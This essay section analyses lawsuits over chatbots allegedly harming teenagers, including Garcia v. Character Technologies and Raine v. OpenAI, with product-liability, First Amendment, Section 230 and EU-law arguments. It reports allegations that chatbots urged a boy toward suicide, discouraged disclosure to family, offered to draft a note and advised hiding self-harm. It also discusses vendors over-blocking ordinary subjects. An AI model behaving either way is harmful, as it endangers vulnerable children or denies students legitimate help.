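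Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, then rated for ages 12 and up, lets users talk with chatbots that play characters. He mostly talked with chatbots based on characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some exchanges were romantic or sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to her. He also talked with a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Over the following months he withdrew from his family, quit the junior varsity basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a real therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

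In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told his favorite chatbot character that he could come home to her right away. The chatbot urged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The founders had built a chatbot model, LaMDA, as engineers at Google. She alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the founders then left to start their own company. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired both men.

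In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She found that Garcia hadn't shown a special relationship, since the company never had custody of Sewell. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. The defendants allegedly created such a risk by releasing the app. This duty doesn't depend on custody, so it doesn't end when a student takes a laptop home.

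The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In one case that Conway discussed, a court rejected a product claim against the maker of a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But courts have also let people sue over the way an app works, as when a Florida court treated Lyft's driver app as a product because it had allegedly distracted a driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

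The line between design and content is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the vendor's design produces the words. Conway counted the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems as design choices. She also counted the chatbots' human mannerisms, such as writing "uhm", although these appear in the text itself. Emma Doe's parents would have a strong objection that AI Mode never alerted an adult. Their complaint that it advised her to hide her self-harm is closer to an objection to content, so they would do better to argue that Google failed to build in safeguards against such advice.

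Conway let the companies assert their users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups that represented the family, overstates the ruling by describing it as a conclusion that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires.

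Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress against the remaining defendants. In July 2025 she refused to let them appeal early (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). On January 7, 2026, the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

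### When a chatbot's design is defective

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, it still has to decide whether the design is defective. California has two tests for this, consumer expectations and risk-utility, and a plaintiff there can rely on either. These are also the main tests in other states.

The consumer-expectations test requires a product to be as safe as ordinary consumers expect in any intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their lawsuit against OpenAI. The test lets a parent argue simply that nobody expects a homework tool to help a 13-year-old conceal self-harm.

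In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. A vendor will say that only experts can judge how a language model should behave after thousands of messages. It may add that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. If courts accepted this second argument, vendors would benefit from their own failures, since each widely reported failure would lower what consumers expect. The argument is also weak when the user is a child, or when the parents didn't know about the chatbot.

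In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court told juries applying the risk-utility test to consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product and its users. Once a plaintiff in California shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

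Much of the dispute is likely to be about whether the vendor could have used a safer design. The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability generally requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. California treats a feasible alternative as one factor among several. In North Carolina, which bars strict liability, a family must usually prove that the manufacturer unreasonably failed to adopt a safer, practical and feasible design. If North Carolina law governs Emma's case, her parents will need to describe such a design and show that it would have prevented or reduced the harm.

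Consider a chatbot that gives a student a hotline number when she first mentions suicide, then goes on discussing it with her for three hours. Her family could propose several alternatives:

- After the referral, the chatbot declines to return to the subject and keeps repeating how to get help.
- The session ends, or long sessions are impossible on student accounts in the first place.
- The system alerts a trained adult at the school.
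- On children's accounts, the chatbot stores no memory of earlier confidences and avoids phrases that suggest it has feelings. Garcia (2025), in her testimony to the US Senate, objected to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Each of these safeguards has side effects. A child whose conversation ends abruptly may feel rejected and have nobody else to talk to late at night. An alert sent to a parent could endanger a child whom that parent is abusing. Students writing essays about *Hamlet* would set off false alarms. A jury would have to weigh these side effects, but the safeguards would interfere less with the purpose of a product sold for schoolwork than with that of one sold to adults as a companion, because schools don't buy it for long conversations about personal problems.

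Vendors can also object that engineers can't compare the designs of two language models the way they can compare two ladders. The same model may answer the same message differently on two occasions, and a change that improves one reply may make others worse. A family would therefore struggle to prove that a differently trained model wouldn't have written a particular sentence. The objection is much weaker for features outside the model, such as a time limit or an off switch, because they work the same way every time.

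Sometimes the vendor has already built the alternative. Google restricted its Gemini models by age in other products but left AI Mode open to student accounts, so it would have trouble arguing that age restrictions were impractical. Emma's parents could also point to the earlier Gemini model, which they say was safer.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents make a similar argument using OpenAI's earlier rules. Adam, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The most detailed account is the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC wrote. No jury has tested its allegations.

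Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork on subjects such as geometry, chemical formulas, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. He also asked about colleges and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that fall he told it that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his grandmother and his dog died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. By March 2025 he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. His parents allege that it presented itself as the only listener who knew him, discouraged him from showing his distress to his family, gave him information about suicide and offered to draft a note.

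According to the complaint, OpenAI's guidelines had required ChatGPT since July 2022 to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, the company replaced that rule. Under the new guidance, which TIME quotes, the chatbot was not to "change or quit the conversation" and was also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The parents can therefore point to a specific alternative design, the rule OpenAI used until May 2024. OpenAI could answer that a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person feeling worse, and a jury would probably hear from experts on both sides.

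The parents also argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, since ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. This shows that the company can make the chatbot refuse a request, but not that software can reliably tell when a teenager is in danger. By the parents' own account, OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero. That may help them prove that the product was defective, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that OpenAI had everything it needed to recognize the danger.

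On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal answer in November 2025, it denied that it had caused Adam's death, blamed his misuse of the product, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that number is right, OpenAI can show that it had a safeguard that often worked as intended. The parents can reply that they object to a design that lets a chatbot refer a boy for help 100 times and continue the conversation each time.

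The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California combined it with similar suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Of the eight cases discussed in the motion to combine them, only Adam's and a 17-year-old's involved minors, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman did not approve the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, suggests that the litigation could last for years.

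OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, as Character Technologies argued in Florida about its own app. Ayanian thinks the argument may succeed because courts have typically viewed software as a service. But the California decision he cites is a 1984 tax case about programs on punch cards, which is weak authority on who should pay for an injury. If OpenAI wins on this point, the Raines would have to rely mainly on negligence and show that OpenAI's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which is California's test for causation.

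### Use that the vendor should have expected

OpenAI's misuse defense draws on an old rule that manufacturers aren't responsible for uses they had no reason to expect. The rule doesn't protect them from foreseeable misuse, which the maker didn't intend but should have expected and designed for. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), for example, a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in crashes, because crashes are common even though cars aren't intended for them.

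*Spruill v. Boyle-Midway* (1962) is closer to the situation of a child with a chatbot. A 14-month-old died after drinking furniture polish, and another federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the companies responsible for the polish. They should have expected people to keep it in homes with small children, even though it isn't meant for drinking.

A vendor that supplies chatbots to schools should expect some students to be lonely or depressed, and some of those students to confide in a program that answers kindly at any hour. Megan Garcia's complaint cites concerns that Google employees raised years ago about users reading too much meaning into a chatbot's words. If the allegation is true, Google knew about the basic problem before chatbots reached schools.

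The families also describe a similar progression. Adam Raine, Emma Doe and Mathias Habib all began with schoolwork. Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his father is suing OpenAI. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, ChatGPT drew Mathias into dark philosophical conversations without his asking. If so, it would be hard to call his use misuse. Three cases chosen by plaintiffs' lawyers can't show how often this happens, but a family only has to prove that a careful company would have anticipated it.

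The dates also make it harder for Google to argue that it didn't expect people to use a search tool this way. Megan Garcia had named it as a defendant in October 2024, and the Raines' account of a student whose chatbot conversations moved from homework to despair became public in August 2025. Emma's heavy use began that December. Google's argument would have weakened further each month as her messages accumulated on its servers.

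OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, so the company can say that a teenager who signed up alone broke the rules. A vendor largely loses this defense when it supplies accounts to a middle school, because it knows that children will use them.

A vendor's defense that it couldn't have foreseen the harm is stronger when the harm depends on one person's hidden plan. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it couldn't have known what he was planning. The defense is weaker for student suicides, because a vendor can expect a small share of any large group of teenagers to be suicidal, even if it doesn't know which ones.

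### Whom the vendor has to warn

A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about a product's remaining risks even when the design is acceptable. Chatbots usually come with a notice that they can make mistakes, and such notices have helped vendors in court. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* mentions a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation over false statements by ChatGPT and lost, partly because the company had warned users about errors. But a warning about factual errors does not alert parents to the risk that their daughter may become dependent on the chatbot or hear her worst thoughts about herself confirmed.

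A vendor might argue that it warned the district, and that the district should have told families. The law sometimes accepts this argument under the sophisticated-intermediary rule. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by warning its direct customer, or by selling to a customer that knows or should know about the specific danger. The supplier must also reasonably rely on that customer to pass the warning on. Courts judge whether that reliance was reasonable by considering how serious the risk is, how likely the customer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could effectively have warned users itself.

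These considerations mostly count against the vendor of a school chatbot. The risk includes a child's death. Districts have many notices to send and limited expertise in AI. The vendor can put a message on the student's screen at any time, which an asbestos supplier could never do. But a child in distress may ignore the message or not understand it, so a warning to parents is more useful. The vendor has a better argument for relying on the district to warn parents, because the district usually has their addresses even when the vendor doesn't.

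Courts normally let a drug company warn doctors instead of patients, because a doctor decides what suits each patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio after taking a vaccine at a mass immunization clinic, where no doctor made that individual decision. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine. A district that turns on a chatbot for every eighth grader is more like the clinic than the doctor, because it doesn't decide whether the chatbot suits each student.

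Warning the district is enough only if the warning describes the actual danger and the vendor has good reason to think parents will hear about it. A contract requiring the district to notify parents before activating the product would help the vendor, but a general sentence in an administrator's guide probably wouldn't.

The family must also prove that a warning would have changed what happened. Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger, and Conway accepted that as sufficient at the pleading stage. Emma's parents can point out that her school had already blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, which suggests that it would have acted on a clear warning about AI Mode if Google had given it a way to do so.

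A vendor that falsely claims its product is safe is in a worse position than one that says nothing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging mainly that it had made unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. A vendor that makes such claims to a district can hardly expect the district to warn families. Under the Restatement, even a good warning generally doesn't excuse a company for leaving a danger in place if the company could reasonably have removed the danger by changing the design.

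### When one company trains the model and another sells the tutor

When a vendor builds an AI tutor on another company's model, a family may be able to sue both companies. Under strict liability, the seller of a finished product is normally responsible for all of it, including parts that other companies made, so a family suing the vendor would not have to prove whether a dangerous reply came from the model or from the vendor's instructions. The source of the reply matters more in a negligence suit, because the vendor can argue that it took reasonable care and had no way to find the flaw in the model.

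The developer's liability depends on the component-supplier rule, which Conway applied to Google in *Garcia*. A company that supplies a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a company that had worked with Saturn to design seats for its cars. A court had held that this work wasn't substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car.

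Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's design and provided essential computing services tailored to the startup's needs. Conway held that this was enough for the case to proceed, though it wouldn't have been if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She also let Garcia claim that Google had knowingly assisted the startup's wrongdoing. Google denies the factual basis for these claims. Its spokesman, Jose Castaneda, told the ABA Journal that the company never had a role "in designing or managing" Character.AI's model or technologies.

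Suppose a tutoring company rents a model from OpenAI on the same terms as thousands of other businesses, and the tutor gives a child dangerous advice. OpenAI could argue that a general-purpose model is like sand or gravel, which cannot be defectively designed under the Restatement, and that the tutoring company chose to give it to children. The family could reply that a model's output, unlike sand, can encourage people to act, and that a model that tends to agree with whatever a distressed user says is defective in any product. If OpenAI's engineers had helped adapt the model for the tutor, the family could also use the second part of the rule.

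This matters most when the vendor is a small startup, because a large award could bankrupt it and leave the family dependent on the developer for compensation.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all bring cases.

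The bill puts most of the responsibility on developers. They would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design or warnings, for breaking express promises about the product, and for selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Deployers are those who use or operate an AI system or provide it for others to use. They would mainly be liable for substantially modifying or intentionally misusing the system, but could also be liable in the developer's place if an injured person can't recover damages from the developer, for example because it is insolvent.

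A district that gives students chatbot accounts would probably count as a deployer. If it used the product as the vendor intended, a family would have little reason to sue it under the bill but might still have a negligence claim under state law. A tutoring company that substantially changes a model could be treated like a developer. The bill would also restrict contracts that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability, so a developer couldn't use its terms of service to avoid these claims.

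The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress hadn't passed it by early December 2026. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it with a new lead sponsor, since Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind.

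Manufacturers are liable without proof of carelessness for death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A student who develops a depressive disorder because of a defective chatbot could therefore claim compensation even if she never hurts herself. Distress without a medically recognized condition isn't enough. American courts have traditionally been more cautious about compensating psychological harm without physical injury.

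Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and the particular needs of the group it is meant for. A vendor that markets a chatbot to schools would therefore have to meet expectations about children's safety. The preamble may leave a gap, because under it information, such as the content of e-books, isn't a product. A vendor could argue that a harmful reply is only information, and European courts would then face much the same problem as Conway did in separating design from content.

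Families would find it easier to get evidence and prove their claims. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions could decide a case in which the family has only fragments of its child's conversations, though the company can try to disprove them.

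Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and the injured person can recover the full amount from either. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative can be liable too. A school's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the vendor owes the child, although the vendor might be able to recover part of the money from the school under national law. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

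Manufacturers still have some defenses. They can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. After the American lawsuits, a vendor would have trouble arguing that nobody could have known a chatbot might encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

Chatbots already on the market on December 9 initially remain under the older rules. But vendors update these products constantly, and the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A family may therefore have to prove which version of the chatbot its child was using and how much the vendor had changed it.

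## The case against tort liability for what chatbots say

Some lawyers think courts should not award damages for what a chatbot writes, whoever the defendant is. One of them is Clay Calvert, a free speech scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists three questions that private settlements will leave open: whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's words, whether a chatbot is a product, and whether anyone can say what caused a suicide. In an earlier essay, Calvert asked what the many people who use chatbots without coming to harm would lose if courts imposed liability. Chatbot companies make similar arguments in court. Calvert thinks chatbot makers should adopt many safeguards, but he objects to having juries set the standard through damages.

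### Free speech and the right to listen

The First Amendment limits private lawsuits over speech as well as government restrictions on it, because a court that orders someone to pay for their words is using the government's power. The Supreme Court established this in a libel case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and courts have since applied it to other torts. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

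Calvert argues that if chatbot output has the same protection, most tort claims over it will fail unless the family can prove incitement, which is speech intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Few families could prove this about a chatbot, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to intend something, and suicide is not a crime in most states.

Defenders of this view think the First Amendment can apply even when no human wrote each sentence. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court protected the games even though players help determine what happens in them by interacting with computer-controlled characters.

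In *Garcia*, Character Technologies relied heavily on its users' rights. It argued in a brief, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, that people have a constitutional right to hear speech "regardless of its source". On this argument, it doesn't matter whether a machine can be a speaker, because the listeners are human. EFF, a digital rights group that filed its own brief in the case, warned that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it.

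*The Listener's First Amendment* points out that Judge Conway let the company defend its users' right to receive speech, even though she wouldn't yet call the chatbot's output speech. An AEI commentary also criticizes her for drawing on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concerns about companies' editorial decisions, when the case was about what users may hear.

The best reply is that chatbot output is speech, but that this doesn't settle who pays for the harm it causes. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who could find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable, reasoning that the First Amendment doesn't excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Patients can likewise sue therapists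 for careless advice.

In the criminal case *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a man had urged people he met online to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state couldn't punish him for advising or encouraging suicide, but could punish him for assisting one, even if he used only words. A court that applied this distinction in a tort case might protect a chatbot's gloomy conversation about whether life has meaning, but not practical help it gave a particular child. Emma Doe's parents allege both encouragement and practical help, so they could lose only part of their case. The distinction wouldn't affect their complaint that AI Mode never alerted an adult.

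### Ideas are not products

Chatbot companies try to avoid strict liability by arguing that they provide a service that delivers ideas, not a product. Their best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became critically ill after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A vendor can argue that if a publisher isn't liable for a dangerous error in a reference book, it shouldn't be liable for a similar error in a chatbot's answer.

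The same court recognized an exception for aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, and suggested that another might cover software that fails to work as designed. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when a student asks it for the date of a battle, but less so when it draws on what she said last week to write a reply for her alone.

Two California judges have disagreed about whether product liability law applies to social media apps. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected strict liability claims against social media companies because she didn't consider their platforms products. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees similar suits in federal court in Oakland, examined the apps feature by feature and let some product claims continue. Both judges also allowed negligence claims, which don't depend on whether an app is a product.

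### Why Section 230 may not protect chatbots

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) has protected internet companies from many lawsuits by barring courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Legislators worried that such rulings would discourage companies from moderating.

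Section 230's protection covers only other people's information. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. Instagram hosts the posts a teenager writes, but Google's model composes the answer when she types a question into AI Mode, so Google is at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point about AI at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

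A vendor could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and that the student's own messages shaped the reply. This argument has some force when an AI Overview closely paraphrases a web page and links to it. It is much weaker when a chatbot allegedly advised a girl to hide her self-harm from her family, because no other website or user wrote that advice.

The two legal defenses are also awkward to combine. To use Section 230, a company has to argue that the chatbot's words are someone else's, but to claim a speaker's First Amendment rights, it has to argue that they are its own. That may be one reason to rely on listeners' rights, which don't depend on who wrote the words.

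### What the social media trials decided

Section 230 clearly covers posts on social media, so families who sue social media companies have had to focus on design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Their lawsuits are the closest test of whether courts can separate how a product works from its content.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a suit by a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she became addicted to their apps as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta was to pay 70% and Google 30%. TikTok and Snap, Snapchat's owner, had settled before the trial. The defendants often objected during the five weeks of testimony that questions were straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

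Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on June 9. She wrote that Section 230 doesn't address the companies' design choices and noted that jurors were repeatedly told not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). She found substantial evidence that Meta's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too.

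The appeal judges could still decide that the trial judge drew the line between design and content in the wrong place. Endless scrolling holds people's attention only if there is content in the feed, and jurors who were told to ignore that content may not have managed to. The next Los Angeles test case didn't produce a second verdict. Mion (2026), in *Google's YouTube reaches settlement in lawsuit alleging child social media addiction*, reported in June that YouTube had settled with the plaintiff, a 15-year-old from Florida. The plaintiff dropped her claim against Meta days before the trial, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Meta Dodges Second Teen Harm Trial as Plaintiff Drops Case*.

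New Mexico's attorney general instead sued Meta on behalf of the state. In March a jury found that the company had violated a consumer protection law 75,000 times by misrepresenting or concealing the risks of its platforms, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. He ordered it to pay another $567 million and adopt safeguards for five years, including some for its AI chatbots, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. Meta said it would appeal. The order sets no deadline for introducing the safeguards, as PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* noted.

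Later that month, about a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states. Meta put the total at $18 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). About 30% of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safeguards and together paying the same amount. The settlement needs a court's approval and does not decide whether the states were right about the law.

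More than 1,600 school districts have also sued the social media companies to recover the cost of counseling students and dealing with disruption (Boninger 2026, *Taken for a Googley Ride*). In February 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to end their claims before trial (AEI, *Public School Districts and Social Media Addiction*). The first trial was to be for Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky district with fewer than 2,000 students, which had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year mental health program (The Next Web, *Meta settles bellwether Kentucky case, ending first school-district trial*). In May the district settled for $27 million, of which Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube about $2 million.

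In November YouTube agreed in principle to pay around $3 billion to thousands of districts. The deal depends on a majority of them signing, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). Meta, Snap and TikTok still face a trial in February 2027 over claims by a district in Tucson, Arizona.

Breathitt's agreement with Google also covers an AI product, although the lawsuit was about YouTube. Boninger obtained the text and found that the district had released Google from future claims over Gemini for Education, Google Search and Chromebooks. She thinks other districts should refuse such terms. The release covers the district's own claims, so it shouldn't by itself prevent an injured student from suing.

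These cases help families most when the families object to features that chatbots share with social media. A jury can assess unlimited late-night use of a chatbot much as the Los Angeles jury assessed autoplay. But a chatbot's flattery and its tendency to agree are in its words, whereas a feed scrolls the same way whatever the posts contain. If a judge told jurors to ignore the content of Emma's conversations, they would have to ignore much of what her parents say was wrong with the design.

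### When a harm has many causes

On causation, Calvert argues that many things influence a suicide. OpenAI makes the same argument about Adam Raine, citing problems he had before he used ChatGPT. Meta says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

But tort law doesn't require a single cause. The Los Angeles jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid acknowledged evidence that genes, family, neighborhood and wider social conditions affect mental health. He still found Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of the state's youth mental health crisis, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He required Meta to remedy only its own contribution to the nuisance.

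Evidence that social media harmed children across a state may not be enough to prove that it harmed one child. Zachary Ward, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That is a large effect on public health, but if a court knew nothing else about a particular child, the estimate would imply a 79% chance that she would have had the problem anyway. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm.

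A family suing over a chatbot needs evidence about its own child, and it may have more of that evidence than a family suing over social media. Saved conversations can show what the child wrote, how the chatbot replied and what she did next. They can also help the defendant by showing that she was already suicidal when she first logged in or that she ignored repeated referrals for help. The company may also argue that she would have found the same information elsewhere, but that argument is weaker against a claim that months of conversation deepened her despair.

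Some families, perhaps many, will fail to prove causation. But Calvert himself describes causation as a case-by-case question, so it is a poor reason to keep every case from a jury.

### What vendors might stop offering

Calvert (2025) asks in *Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots* whether protecting a few users would sacrifice the rights of many. He compares the problem with *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a challenge to a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. The law shields minors but burdens adults who are entitled to see the material. The Supreme Court upheld it in June 2025, so the Constitution permits at least some burden on adults to protect children.

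Liability could make chatbot vendors too cautious. A vendor may have to pay if an answer contributes to a death, but hardly anyone sues over a refusal to answer, so the safest course might be to block whole subjects. A student's chatbot tutor might then be unable to discuss the symptoms of depression, the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet* or the poems of Sylvia Plath. A small company that earns a few dollars per student might leave the school market.

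Something like this has already happened outside schools. The University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment* describes how Character.AI, after families sued, announced that it would stop letting users under 18 have open-ended chats. Calvert's side can argue that this is lost speech. The families can reply that Character.AI should have made the change sooner, because its romantic characters talked with 14-year-olds.

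School web filters are a closer comparison because, like chatbots, they have to separate dangerous material from useful material. In 2002 the Kaiser Family Foundation tested filters of the kind used in schools. The least restrictive settings blocked 87% of pornographic sites and about 1% of health sites. The strictest settings blocked 91% of pornographic sites but also 24% of health sites. A chatbot vendor that fears lawsuits could likewise block far more useful material for a small reduction in harmful material.

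False alarms are a bigger problem when real crises are rare. OpenAI, in a statement that Calvert quotes, calls conversations that raise concerns such as suicidal thinking "extremely rare". Suppose one student conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and a detector catches it but also wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 100. The detector would then flag about ten harmless conversations for every real crisis.

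The harm to those ten students depends on the safeguard. If the chatbot refuses to continue, they lose help with their homework. If it shows a hotline number and goes on explaining *Hamlet*, they lose very little, though that response may do too little for the student in danger. A vendor sued for negligence can explain to the jury why it rejected a more restrictive precaution. Teachers are also likely to complain about a tutor that refuses to discuss slavery or the Holocaust, which gives the vendor a commercial reason to avoid excessive restrictions.

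Calvert's concern is more convincing when a family sues over a single bad sentence, because no vendor can rule out every such sentence without refusing many ordinary questions. It is much less convincing when the family wants a time limit on student accounts, because the limit would not restrict which subjects students can ask about.

### Speech inside a school

Schools may restrict speech in ways that a legislature may not. In *Hazelwood School District v. Kuhlmeier* (1988), a principal removed two pages from a student newspaper produced in a journalism class. The Supreme Court held that schools can control student speech in such activities if their actions are reasonably related to teaching. They have similar freedom to choose teaching materials. In *Chiras v. Miller* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a textbook author had no First Amendment right to make Texas approve his environmental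 science book. A vendor would have as much trouble forcing a district to keep using its chatbot.

Students might have a somewhat better argument if the chatbot resembles a library. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), four justices wrote that a school board may not remove library books simply because it dislikes their ideas, although they accepted that boards have more freedom over the curriculum. An algebra tutor is plainly part of the curriculum, but a general chatbot that students use for their own questions is harder to classify. Even under *Pico*, a school could turn off a chatbot because it was unsafe.

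A school's power to choose its own materials weakens the argument that students have a right to hear what a chatbot says. If a school can lawfully switch a chatbot off, its students have at most a limited right to hear from it on their school accounts. A student who uses the same chatbot on her own phone has a stronger claim. The school's power also doesn't mean that a court may award damages for the chatbot's words, because a school that chooses its own materials isn't punishing anyone for speaking.

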